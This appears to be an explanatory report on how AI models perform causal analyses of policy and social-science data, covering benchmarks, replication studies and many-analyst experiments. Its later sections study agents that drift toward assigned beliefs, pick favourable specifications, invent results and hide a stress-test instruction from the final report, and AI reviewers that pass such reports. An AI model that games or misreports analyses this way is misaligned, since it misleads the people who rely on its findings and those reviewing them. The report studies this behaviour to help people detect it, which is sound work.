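TasteVal doesn't require an explanation, so a training recipe that works earns full credit even if the model is wrong about why. Jaffe and Sherburn found weaknesses that would matter more if the goal were to find the cause. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also typically changed one thing at a time, while Fable bundled several training runs into one experiment.

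Whether a manager needs to know the cause depends on the decision. Suppose an agent suggests trying remote days and a pay rise together in one office, and resignations fall by more than chance could explain. If the manager only wants to keep people in that office, continuing both may be enough. If another office can afford only one of them, the manager needs to know which one worked, and the agent should have tested them separately.

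## Models that re-analyse published policy studies

Governments rarely cut bus fares or change election rules at random, so economists and political scientists mostly learn about policies from records of what governments happened to do. They use research designs that look in those records for a comparison close to the one an experiment would have created. Language models now apply the same designs to new data and to the data behind published studies.

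Each design requires identification and estimation. Identification is the argument that, under stated assumptions, the data can reveal the estimand, the exact causal quantity the analysis sets out to measure. Estimation is the calculation that follows. A model can finish the calculation in seconds and write it up well even when the identification argument fails.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a city cuts its bus fares and a neighbouring city does not. The table gives monthly bus trips per resident.

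| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City that cut fares | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Neighbouring city | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Gap between the cities | 2 | 5 | +3 |

A model could write any of these sentences about it:

> Cheaper fares drew residents out of their cars, raising bus use by 6 trips a month.

> Thanks to cheaper fares, residents make 5 more trips a month than people in the neighbouring city.

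> Allowing for growth that also occurred next door, the fare cut raised bus use by 3 trips a month.

All three read well, and each number comes correctly from the table. The first sentence compares before with after and credits the fare cut with all the growth, although bus use also grew where fares stayed the same. The second compares the end values and credits the fare cut with a gap of 2 trips that was already there. The third uses difference-in-differences:

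effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before) = (16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3

This answer depends on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the fare cut, bus use in the first city would have risen by 3 trips, as it did next door, and reached 13. Nobody observed that 13, and it would be 13.75 (10 × 11/8) if bus use in the two cities tends to grow by the same percentage rather than the same number of trips. The effect would then be only 2.25.

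Earlier data can cast doubt on the assumption. Suppose that in the year before the fare cut, bus use rose from 7 to 10 trips in the first city and from 7 to 8 in the second. The first city's increase was already 2 trips larger. If that difference had continued, the fare cut would account for only 1 of the 3 trips.

Similar earlier trends are reassuring but not decisive. Noisy data can hide a difference, and something else may have changed at the same time as the fares, such as the opening of a new bus lane. A placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, can help detect that kind of change. If pensioners already travelled free, an apparent effect of 3 trips among them would point to a cause other than the fare cut. The analyst should also check whether people in the first city put off journeys until the cut took effect, and whether people from the second city used the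 cheaper buses.

### Instrumental variables

Sometimes the people who receive a treatment differ from everyone else in ways nobody recorded. For example, a plain comparison can't show whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next, because regular voters do both. An instrument changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Coppock and Green studied voting habits using an American campaign that sent letters to randomly chosen households before an election in November 2007, and these letters could serve as the instrument.

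With Z for the instrument, D for the treatment and Y for the outcome, the formula is:

effect = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two things vary together. When people either get a letter or don't, the formula divides the letter's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. Suppose the letters raised turnout in November from 30% to 34% and turnout in the following January's election from 20% to 21%. The estimated effect of voting in November on the chance of voting in January is 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percentage points. Economists call this a local average treatment effect because it applies only to people whose November vote depended on the letter. The estimate also requires that the letters put nobody off voting.

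An instrument can give a wrong estimate if it affects the outcome other than through the treatment. If half of the one-point rise in January happened because people still had the letter on the fridge, the true effect is 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5 points. A weak instrument magnifies such errors. If the letters had raised November turnout by only half a point, the same direct effect of the letter would have added 100 points to the estimate (0.5 ÷ 0.5).

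The data show directly how strong the instrument is. They can't rule out every side route, but a placebo test can reveal one. In a town that held no November election, the letters should have made no difference in January.

### Regression discontinuity

Many rules have a cutoff. Suppose the manager's company gives remote days to everyone with a performance score of 70 or more. Comparing all remote workers with everyone else would mix up remote work and performance, but people who scored 69 are much like people who scored 70. The formula is:

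effect at the cutoff = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

If 6% of the staff just above the cutoff resign and 8% of those just below it do, remote days lower resignations by 2 percentage points among staff who score about 70, assuming that the resignation rate would have changed smoothly around that score without remote days. The comparison provides little evidence about people who score 40 or 95.

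Bunching at the cutoff is a bad sign. If 160 people scored exactly 70 and only 40 scored 69, supervisors have probably been raising the scores of people they want to keep, and those people may differ in how likely they are to leave. The analyst can also look for jumps where there should be none, such as in length of service at 70 or in resignations at 65. The width of the score band matters too, because a wide band includes people who are less alike and a narrow one leaves few people to compare.

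### Adjustment for observed factors

If there is no earlier period, instrument or cutoff, the analyst can adjust for recorded factors, as with the hospital's mild and severe cases:

effect = adjusted average for the treated − adjusted average for the untreated = 70% − 65% = 5 percentage points

The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded factors, whether someone gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. It also needs both treated and untreated people for every combination of those factors. If every senior employee works remotely, the records can't show how senior employees would behave without remote work.

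A placebo outcome, one that the treatment cannot have changed, can reveal a hidden difference between the groups. If remote workers already took fewer sick days in the year before they got remote days, the adjustment has missed such a difference. The E-value helps to judge how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the estimated effect.

### Naming a design and specifying it

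*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests whether a model can choose among these designs and fill in the details. It contains 174 questions on 139 datasets, drawn from 73 published papers in political science and three textbooks. For each question, GPT-5.3 received the data and a description of the variables, and could run Python code. It had to name the design, treatment, outcome, controls and exact causal quantity, add details such as the cutoff, and give an estimate.

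The model named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%. Much of that drop occurs because a specification has six parts and all of them must be right. The model got each part right between 71% and 96% of the time, and if errors on the parts were independent, it would have got all six right about a third of the time.

| Design | Questions | Right strategy | Whole design right | Median error in the estimate |
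|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment for observed factors | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

The model scored only 11% on regression discontinuity, mostly because of a label. In 28 of the 44 questions, it called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", a term that the benchmark reserves for instrumental variables but many economists use for both methods.

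The 40% for adjustment also has a narrow cause. All 24 strategy errors there came from one group of textbook questions about specialist home visits to infants, where the model classified the studies as randomised trials. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. The programme behind the data did assign families at random in the 1980s, and that fact may also have influenced the model's answers. But researchers who use the data for exercises usually remove some of the treated children to create confounding, so the correct answer requires adjustment.

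The errors in choosing controls are more worrying. The model left out a control it needed in 42 cases and included one it should have excluded in 10. For a question about how parliamentary quotas for women affect public spending on health, the model used no controls, whereas the reference answer adjusts for earlier characteristics of each country, such as aid and trade.

The opposite mistake would be to control for a mediator, here the share of women in parliament. If quotas raise health spending by getting more women elected, controlling for that share would remove the effect from the comparison. The extra control can look like diligence in a written report because it lengthens the list of factors the analyst has "accounted for".

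Another question concerned a study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Parents who go on to have more children differ from those who stop, so the study relied on the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. The model identified the treatment and outcome correctly, but it adjusted for observed factors and never mentioned an instrument.

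A model can produce a good estimate from a bad design. On the adjustment questions, the model usually chose the wrong strategy yet came within 4% of the reference estimate, probably because plain and adjusted comparisons give similar numbers in those data. On the instrument questions, it usually chose the right strategy, but its estimates were typically off by 50%. Across the benchmark, 83% of its estimates fell within the reference's 95% interval, and only 1% were significant in the wrong direction. In 21% of cases, its estimate and the reference differed on whether there was a significant effect.

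The benchmark accepts only one specification per question, although several may be defensible, so the 38% reflects a strict standard. The papers are also public, so a model may have been trained on them, which would make the test easier than one using new data.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Real data have no answer key, since nobody knows the true effect of a quota. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, therefore scored models on synthetic data, for which they could calculate a reference estimate. They separate four layers of correctness:

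1. The model recognises the right family of methods.
2. It specifies the design correctly, including the estimand and the comparison group.
3. Its code runs.
4. Its estimate matches the reference.

Seven models each wrote code for 100 datasets, and 426 of the 700 programs ran without error. Of those 426, 66 (15.5%) still failed, 40 because the estimate was too far from the reference and 26 because the scorer found no estimate of the requested effect. More than half of the 66 failures came from a weak older version of Kimi. Without that model, the failure rate was 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 6 of its 94 programs that ran.

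The written answers did little to show which responses had failed. A simple keyword search for the direction of the effect matched the true direction in 68% of responses with a correct estimate and 60% of those without one.

The standard for "too far" is generous. An estimate passes if it is within 50% of the reference, so if the right answer is 3, anything from 1.5 to 4.5 passes. In the bus example, the before-after figure of 6 and the end-value figure of 5 would both fail. With a tolerance of 75%, the 5 would pass, and with 100%, so would the 6 and an estimate of zero. Zhang and colleagues report the failure rate at several tolerances, including 27.2% at a tolerance of 10% and 14.1% at a tolerance of 100%. Even at 100%, then, about one in seven of the programs that ran either missed by more than the size of the effect or gave no usable number.

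For each type of design, the researchers chose one estimator and compared every answer with the estimate it gives on the same data. This reference is fairer than the effect they had built into the simulation, because chance alone moved the reference estimate 10% or more away from that effect in 58 of the 100 datasets. But it penalises a model that makes another defensible choice, such as a narrower band around a cutoff, which may partly explain why regression discontinuity had the highest failure rate, at 23%. Changes to the scoring method lowered the overall failure rate from 56.1% to 15.5% but hardly affected which models did best, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the failure rate.

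In an early trial, nine models wrote programs for a regression-discontinuity task. All nine programs ran, and six gave the right answer. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both returned 5.075 instead of the reference value of 1.428, because both applied a standard program to a restricted range of the data that left only about 21 effective observations. A reader who asked how many observations the estimate used would have had good reason to doubt it. People often ask a second model to confirm the first model's answer, but doing that with these two would have confirmed the error. Models trained on similar textbooks and code can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analysts.

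### How much the design matters

To find out how much of the trouble came from bad designs, Zhang and colleagues paired 23 real papers with synthetic datasets of the same structure. Nine models read a description of each study and committed to a design before seeing any data. In a new session, each model was given its design and wrote code for it. The researchers then repeated the second step with the reference design instead of the model's own. An answer counted only if the estimate was within half a standard error of the reference and the standard error was about right, a much stricter test than the 50% tolerance.

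Supplying the reference design raised the success rate from 15.0% to 51.5%. The information supplied also specified the units, the rules for choosing the sample and the method for calculating standard errors. But success on the estimate alone rose by nearly as much, from 21.1% to 53.6%, so the gain does not depend on how the models calculated standard errors.

Models given the right design still fail half the time, but most of these failures seem to come from code that did not run rather than from faulty causal analysis. In cases where a model's code ran with both designs, the right design raised success from 35.9% to 98.5%. The models had a single attempt, few software libraries and a length limit. An agent that could rerun and repair its code would avoid many of these failures.

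Another weakness, which the researchers examined themselves, is that agents from the Claude family drafted the reference designs, and the two Claude models benefited most from them. Models from the same family may share conventions that a written design leaves out. Without those two models, success still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. The result went in the same direction on six new pairs, but on the last two the gain came entirely from the Claude models.

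Telling a model that it is wrong helps only sometimes. In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues told three models that an estimate had failed the test and let them revise the analysis once. The models repaired 8 of the 36 failed estimates. Most readers could not give that hint, because they don't know the estimate is wrong.

### Running code and declining to answer

Models can also ignore the data and reason from the names of the variables. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave three models data on a drink and people's health, calling the drink "HealthPlus" in one version and "UltraSugar" in another. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time under both names, even when the data showed harm.

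In the main CausalPitfalls test, ten models answered questions about problems such as Simpson's paradox, either directly from the raw data or after writing and running code. Code improved the stronger models' scores. GPT-4.1 went from 25% to 37% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 24% to 32%. The smallest models did no better or got worse, partly because much of their code failed. Mistral 7B fell from 14% to 8%. These models are old, and current agents routinely run code.

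The effect of hints may be more lasting. The easiest questions named the confounder and asked about the paradox, while the hardest asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best model, o4-mini, scored 57% on the easiest and 33% on the hardest, even with code. People who suspect a confounder will therefore get a better analysis by naming it, but those who most need help don't know which confounder to name.

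Sometimes the right response is to say that the data cannot answer the question. During a pilot for CausalVerify, a model chose a design that needed at least 120 days of earlier share prices for each company. The dataset contained only 60, and the model's program stopped with an error. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but at least the program did not silently switch to another method.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models on tasks that each combine an invented story with data generated from hidden equations. If the estimand is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it under the story's assumptions, a model is marked correct only if it declines to give an estimate. A model that always declined would fail the other questions.

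In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability, which nobody measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The subsidy can serve as an instrument, but it can be used to estimate only the effect of irrigation on farms whose decision the subsidy changed. The average effect on all farms cannot be identified without a further assumption, such as that irrigation causes the same amount of erosion on every farm. The models' most common reasoning error was claiming more than a story supported, usually on the basis of an instrument.

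GPT-6 Astra did best on the questions with a right-or-wrong answer, including whether to decline. It got 96% right on a realistic exam and 90% on a harder one. But some models answered nearly every identifiable question correctly and declined only about half of the unidentifiable ones. The models were also overconfident in their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the truth less than 95% of the time, and three quarters of the misses occurred because the interval was too narrow rather than off-centre.

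When a useful estimate is available for only some farms, the best answer gives that estimate and says which farms it covers. An economist might think it fussy to refuse an average for all farms, but a model that reports the estimate as the effect of irrigation in general encourages the government to act on farms the estimate doesn't cover.

### Repeating whole studies

When an agent re-analyses a real paper, researchers usually check its result against the published one. Straus and Hall did this in detail for one study. In the Niskanen Center's *Can AI Vibe Research Replace Social Science*, Hall explains that he gave Claude an old paper of his on voting by mail, along with its data and code, and asked for a plan to repeat and extend it. Claude Code then did the work in less than an hour. Straus audited the result independently. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend a Published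 Political Science Paper?*, Straus and Hall (2026) describe it as remarkably good, with small mistakes of a kind that people also make.

The work is harder for agents without the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents received the data and the description of the methods. Their estimates had the same sign as the published ones in 75% to 91% of cases, and the strongest agents matched more than 40% of the figures exactly. Both the 75% and the 91% came from GPT-5.4 running in different agent software, so a model's score depends heavily on the tools around it.

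*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports a similar exercise across 180 studies. Where the models recovered an effect, they reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect only 24% of the time. On the studies that people had also reanalysed, the models matched the effect in 40% of cases and the people in 28%. A mismatch is therefore as much evidence about how papers describe their methods as about the models.

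Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used Claude agents to re-analyse 324 finance and accounting papers that draw on 13 natural experiments, such as a trial in which regulators relaxed the rules on short selling for some shares. The agents rebuilt the data and repeated each paper's main estimate. They reproduced 42% of the estimates for which the paper claimed an effect in a particular direction. Problems with data may explain many of the failures, since the agents found the authors' code or data for only 20 papers and had to use substitute sources for 77. Their success rate was 46 percentage points higher when they had the authors' materials.

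The agents also tried other reasonable ways of analysing each dataset. On average, the share of these analyses in which the original claim held up was 25 percentage points higher for regression discontinuity than for difference-in-differences. That fits the idea that comparing cases on either side of a cutoff requires assuming less than comparing trends. But the result is itself a correlation, and with only 13 experiments, the two groups of papers may differ in many other ways.

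Successful reproduction is good evidence that the agent understood the instructions and that the published number follows from the data. It is not evidence that the number measures a causal effect, because an agent that repeats the analysis exactly will leave out any confounder the original left out.

### An order of checks

It makes sense to check an AI-written causal analysis in the order of its argument, because a mistake in an early step can make all the later ones irrelevant. For example, an estimate that a fare cut raised bus use by 3 trips a month is no use if the code measures the wrong thing, even if the code itself is flawless.

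1. Estimand. Write down whose behaviour the number describes, over what period, and compared with what. Here it is the extra trips per resident in the city that cut fares, compared with the same city in the same year without the cut. It is not a forecast for other cities.
2. Design. Find out which groups the analysis compares and put their averages in a small table. A report that gives 6 has no comparison group. Then go through the controls and note when someone measured each of them. Remove any that the fare cut could have changed, such as car ownership a year later.
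3. Assumptions. Ask which assumption the design needs and what happened in the test most likely to embarrass it. For the fare cut, that means seeing the earlier figures for both cities. "The parallel trends assumption is satisfied" is not an answer.
4. Code. Run it, and count the rows that go in and the rows that remain at the end. Then add 2 trips to every "after" figure for the city that cut fares. The estimate should rise from 3 to exactly 5, and if it doesn't, the code is not calculating what the report describes.
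5. Estimate. Compare it with the small table, and check the units and the number of observations behind it. In the CausalVerify pilot, a mismatch in units that the benchmark's own instructions had left unclear made one set of estimates about 1,055 times too large. The ratio of estimate to standard error hardly changed, so the result looked just as significant as it should have.
6. Robustness. List the reasonable alternatives, such as another comparison city or a longer period, before seeing what they give. Gao and Xiao had an agent fix its list of alternatives in advance, and found that a single choice could make or break 16% of the claims. Careful analysts can disagree about such choices, so a report should show the results of all of them.

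A second model can help with the third step if it checks one assumption at a time. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues, the same four researchers behind CausalVerify, planted 11 flaws one by one in a short invented study. GPT-4o caught 9 when it read the study once and judged everything together. It caught all 11 when it judged each of 11 requirements separately with access to the full text. A version that first searched for relevant passages, and declined to judge when it found none, caught 8.

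Real papers were harder. The searching version found no relevant evidence for about 40% of its assessments of 26 economics papers. In a pilot on five papers, it rated the risk higher than two human annotators did in 25 of the 33 assessments it completed. A checker that raises too many alarms can still help people decide where to look first, but someone who knows the policy has to decide which alarms matter.

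## AI analysts that reach opposite conclusions from one dataset

Competent people can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2018, in which 29 research teams used one football dataset to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). A ratio of 1 would mean equal odds of a red card, so the lowest estimate gives dark-skinned players slightly lower odds than light-skinned players, and the highest gives them nearly three times the odds.

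The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the choices behind such disagreements a "garden of forking paths". Anyone analyzing the manager's personnel records must decide whether to include contractors, whether one remote day a week makes someone a remote worker, whether retirement counts as resignation, how many years to cover and whether to adjust for department. Five choices with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 specifications (complete sets of analytic choices).

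Forking paths can mislead even an analyst who runs a single test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and the usual calculation assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data showed. Suppose an analyst notices that remote workers in sales rarely resign, and tests only sales. If the pattern had appeared in engineering, she would have tested engineering instead. With ten departments and no real effect in any, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

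### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether an analyst's beliefs influence these choices. Their main question was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. The data came from international surveys of about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016, combined with immigration figures for each country.

Twenty AI agents were told they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare. Another 20 were told they wanted looser laws and thought immigration does not undermine that support. All 40 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. None were told to distort anything or reach a particular result. Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round and using the results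 to plan the next ten. It then chose one of its 100 models as its headline finding.

The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it reduces support. On average, their estimates differed by 0.020, which means 2 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys, the gap between the two camps was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Agents also reached opposing conclusions, in line with their assigned beliefs, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

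Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The two groups still differed by 0.008. With no real effect to find, the agents must have reached their opposite answers by making different choices about chance patterns.

In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results on all four questions, but the gap between them grew over the next nine rounds. It grew again when each agent picked a model to report, because the reported model fitted the agent's belief better than its tenth-round models did on average.

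Two agents' notes illustrate the drift. Both had fitted simple models in which more immigration went with less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country with itself over time. That objection is reasonable, and a good referee might have raised it. But an agent that looks for faults only in unwelcome results will keep the welcome ones, faults included. (Across all the models, comparing countries with themselves made a negative result slightly more likely, so this step alone would not usually have produced the answer the agent expected. It could keep looking, though.)

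The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Models that used the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad, were much more likely to give a negative result than models that used the flow of new migrants. Both measures are defensible. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

However, the agents had other influences besides a belief. Their prompts told them to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible and important, and every round began with a reminder to recall their perspective. They also had to try 100 models. Someone who has an opinion and runs one analysis may be much less biased.

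The 72% also depends on a disputed human benchmark, which comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), a study of 158 researchers in 71 teams. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces the study's numbers but finds that the link with ideology loses its significance after adding 80 estimates from four teams that the original coding had effectively dropped. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 specifications, and ideology was significant only in the original and two close variants. *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) replies that the claim of a coding error is "simply false".

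If the critics are right, the agents may have shown a bias that the human teams did not. The evidence about the agents doesn't depend on whether the critics are right, because Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs themselves and kept the data, question and model the same.

### What reviewers of the final reports could see

Most of these analyses passed a review by AI agents. One agent first checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. A second agent, running on GPT-5.4, then read a summary of the sample, measures, controls and model, and decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports on the four questions (86%), and it passed reports from analysts with opposing beliefs at similar rates. The gaps described above come only from reports that passed.

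People with PhD-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Of the 40 analyses, 31 (78%) received a pass from at least two of their three reviewers.

The pass rates are less reliable evidence of the analyses' quality than they seem. The experts agreed with one another only weakly. The AI reviewer gave the same verdict as the experts' majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If it passed 86% of this sample, as it did overall, and the experts' majority passed 78%, random verdicts at those rates would agree about as often (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70). Some of the accepted analyses may well contain serious errors.

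Better reviewers would not solve the main problem, though, because an analyst who ran one model and an analyst who ran 100 and kept the result they liked best can submit identical reports. A referee who reads only the report has to give both the same verdict, just as an inspector of a single agent's run could not tell whether its answer depended on the data. The referee can judge whether the analysis is defensible, but also needs to know what the other defensible analyses found to judge how far it should change anyone's mind.

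Human reviewers in the original experiment may have had more information to judge by. Borjas and Breznau report in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* that peers gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not vary in this way with the agents' beliefs.

Selective reporting used to take a lot of work. One of these agents needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to produce a complete analysis, so someone who wants a particular answer can run 20 analyses for about $34 and submit only the one that best supports it.

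### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give so extreme a result if there were no effect. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would give so extreme a result:

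m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

The doubling counts both ends of the range, as a two-sided p-value does. Suppose that 20 agents analyse the manager's records and estimate these percentage changes in resignations among remote workers:

−33, −24, −19, −16, −14, −12, −11, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, +1, +3, +5

| Reported change | Analyses at or below it | Analyses at or above it | m-value |
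|---|---|---|---|
| −30% | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.10 |
| −15% | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.40 |
| −7.5% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1.00 |
| +4% | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.10 |

The 30% reduction in the manager's paragraph is therefore about as extreme as the most extreme tenth of the analyses. It could still have a tiny p-value, because with enough personnel records each specification gives a precise estimate, but the estimates can remain far apart.

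Twenty analyses are too few to estimate an m-value reliably. Its standard error is roughly 2 × √(s(1 − s)/K), where s is the smaller share and K is the number of independent analyses. For the 30% figure, that gives 2 × √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or about 0.10, which is as large as the m-value.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each of the two beliefs and 20 with none, and logged every model instead of only the final choices. They call this method the Agentic Bootstrap. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed quality control and review, and the whole set cost about $100. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The range of the middle 95% was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so on this question the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than chance variation in the sample did.

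Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 estimates from the human teams. If those estimates had been random draws from the agents' models, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, so its p-value was tiny, while its m-value was 0.03. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' estimates had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

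### Whether the agents share a bias

That interpretation requires the agents' models to be a fair sample of those a reasonable person might have chosen. The manager's 20 agents might include 19 that fail to adjust for seniority and find reductions of 25% to 35%, and one that adjusts for it and finds no change. An analyst who correctly reports no change would then get an m-value of 0.10, which would cast suspicion on the result, while one who reports the confounded 30% would get a value near 1.

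AI agents seem to share habits. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 repeat a task that 164 human teams had already done, testing six hypotheses about trading in a European stock-index future. The AI runs used a narrower set of methods. Most estimated a trend by fitting a straight line, while the human teams split more evenly between that and averaging the yearly changes. The AI runs rarely removed outliers or unusual trading periods, though a fair number of human teams did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. GPT-5.2's estimates were less spread out than the human teams' and, on the more complicated hypotheses, were also shifted away from them. Huang and colleagues take no position on which side was right.

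A narrow reference set makes ordinary human results look extreme. If the human and AI estimates followed bell curves with the same centre, and the human curve were about 30% wider, 13.5% of the human estimates would have m-values below 0.05 without any selective reporting. This model can't be the whole explanation, because about 5% of human estimates would then fall below 0.01, and only 1.8% did. But it shows that slight narrowing can produce an excess of that size.

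Miao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their reference set is sound. First, about 80% of the human estimates used a type of model that the agents also used, though this check doesn't cover the sample, measures or controls. Second, when they rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4, the new set agreed with the original on 93% of the decisions about which human estimates fell below 0.05. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one company's system, but different companies' systems can still share blind spots.

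Another weakness of the comparison with human reports is that the reference set contains every model that the agents tried and that passed review, while the human teams had already chosen what to submit. A careful team may discard a crude first model for good reasons, so even its honest results need not look like random draws from that set. A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask how the analyst arrived at the result, but it doesn't prove cherry-picking, and a high m-value doesn't make the result true.

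### Telling an agent what to find

Bertran and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which agents using four Claude and Qwen models completed 4,946 runs. It covered three questions: the football referees, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. All agents working on the same question had to estimate the same quantity. Each agent's prompt gave it one of five attitudes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited each run.

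| Attitude in the prompt | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest support | 53% |
| Search, and maximise the support at any cost | 57% |

The auditor rejected about a third of all runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. The share of runs in which the AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported was higher with the most insistent attitude than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 points on programming. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

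Those figures compare a sceptic with an analyst told to find support. Agents that only believed or doubted the hypothesis differed modestly, which seems to conflict with the immigration experiment, where belief alone produced a clear gap. The number of models the agents tried may explain the difference. Bertran and colleagues let agents decide how many to try, whereas Miao and colleagues required 100 and kept reminding the agents of their views. The difference probably doesn't arise because Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, since the gap on immigration remained when Miao and colleagues fixed it too. A direct test would keep the same beliefs and vary the number of models.

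The audits also suggest that a reviewer learns more from the process than from the result. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the full transcript, including code and intermediate results. It rejected runs more than twice as often when the agent had been told to search, though many of those runs still passed. The most insistent prompt also included an instruction not to mention in the report that the exercise was a stress test of how far agents could push the data, so someone who read only the report would not have known.

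### Disagreement without assigned beliefs

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock-market fund, without assigning them any beliefs, and asked how six features of the market had changed. For trading volume, one of the six, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Every agent's estimate was statistically significant, and the choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation among the estimates.

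Both answers are correct. Traders exchanged fewer shares, each share cost more, and the total value went up. The agents reached opposite conclusions because "volume" has two ordinary meanings. A reader who saw only one report might never have thought of the other meaning.

The choice of model also affected which method the agents used. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one standard statistic, while every agent running on Claude Opus used a different one. Someone who ran the analysis ten times with Sonnet could have mistaken that model's tendency for a consensus.

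Each agent then revised its work after receiving written reviews from two other AI agents. At this stage, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Finally, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that adopted the same measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%, largely because they copied. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is therefore poor evidence that they have found the right method.

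Like Miao and colleagues, Gao and Xiao found that defensible choices can produce opposite answers and that reviewing reports doesn't remove the disagreement. They didn't test whether beliefs steer agents, since no agent was assigned a belief. Their results support the critics on the m-value's weak point, because all 150 agents fitted a trend line and none used the average of relative changes, which 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged the trend line.

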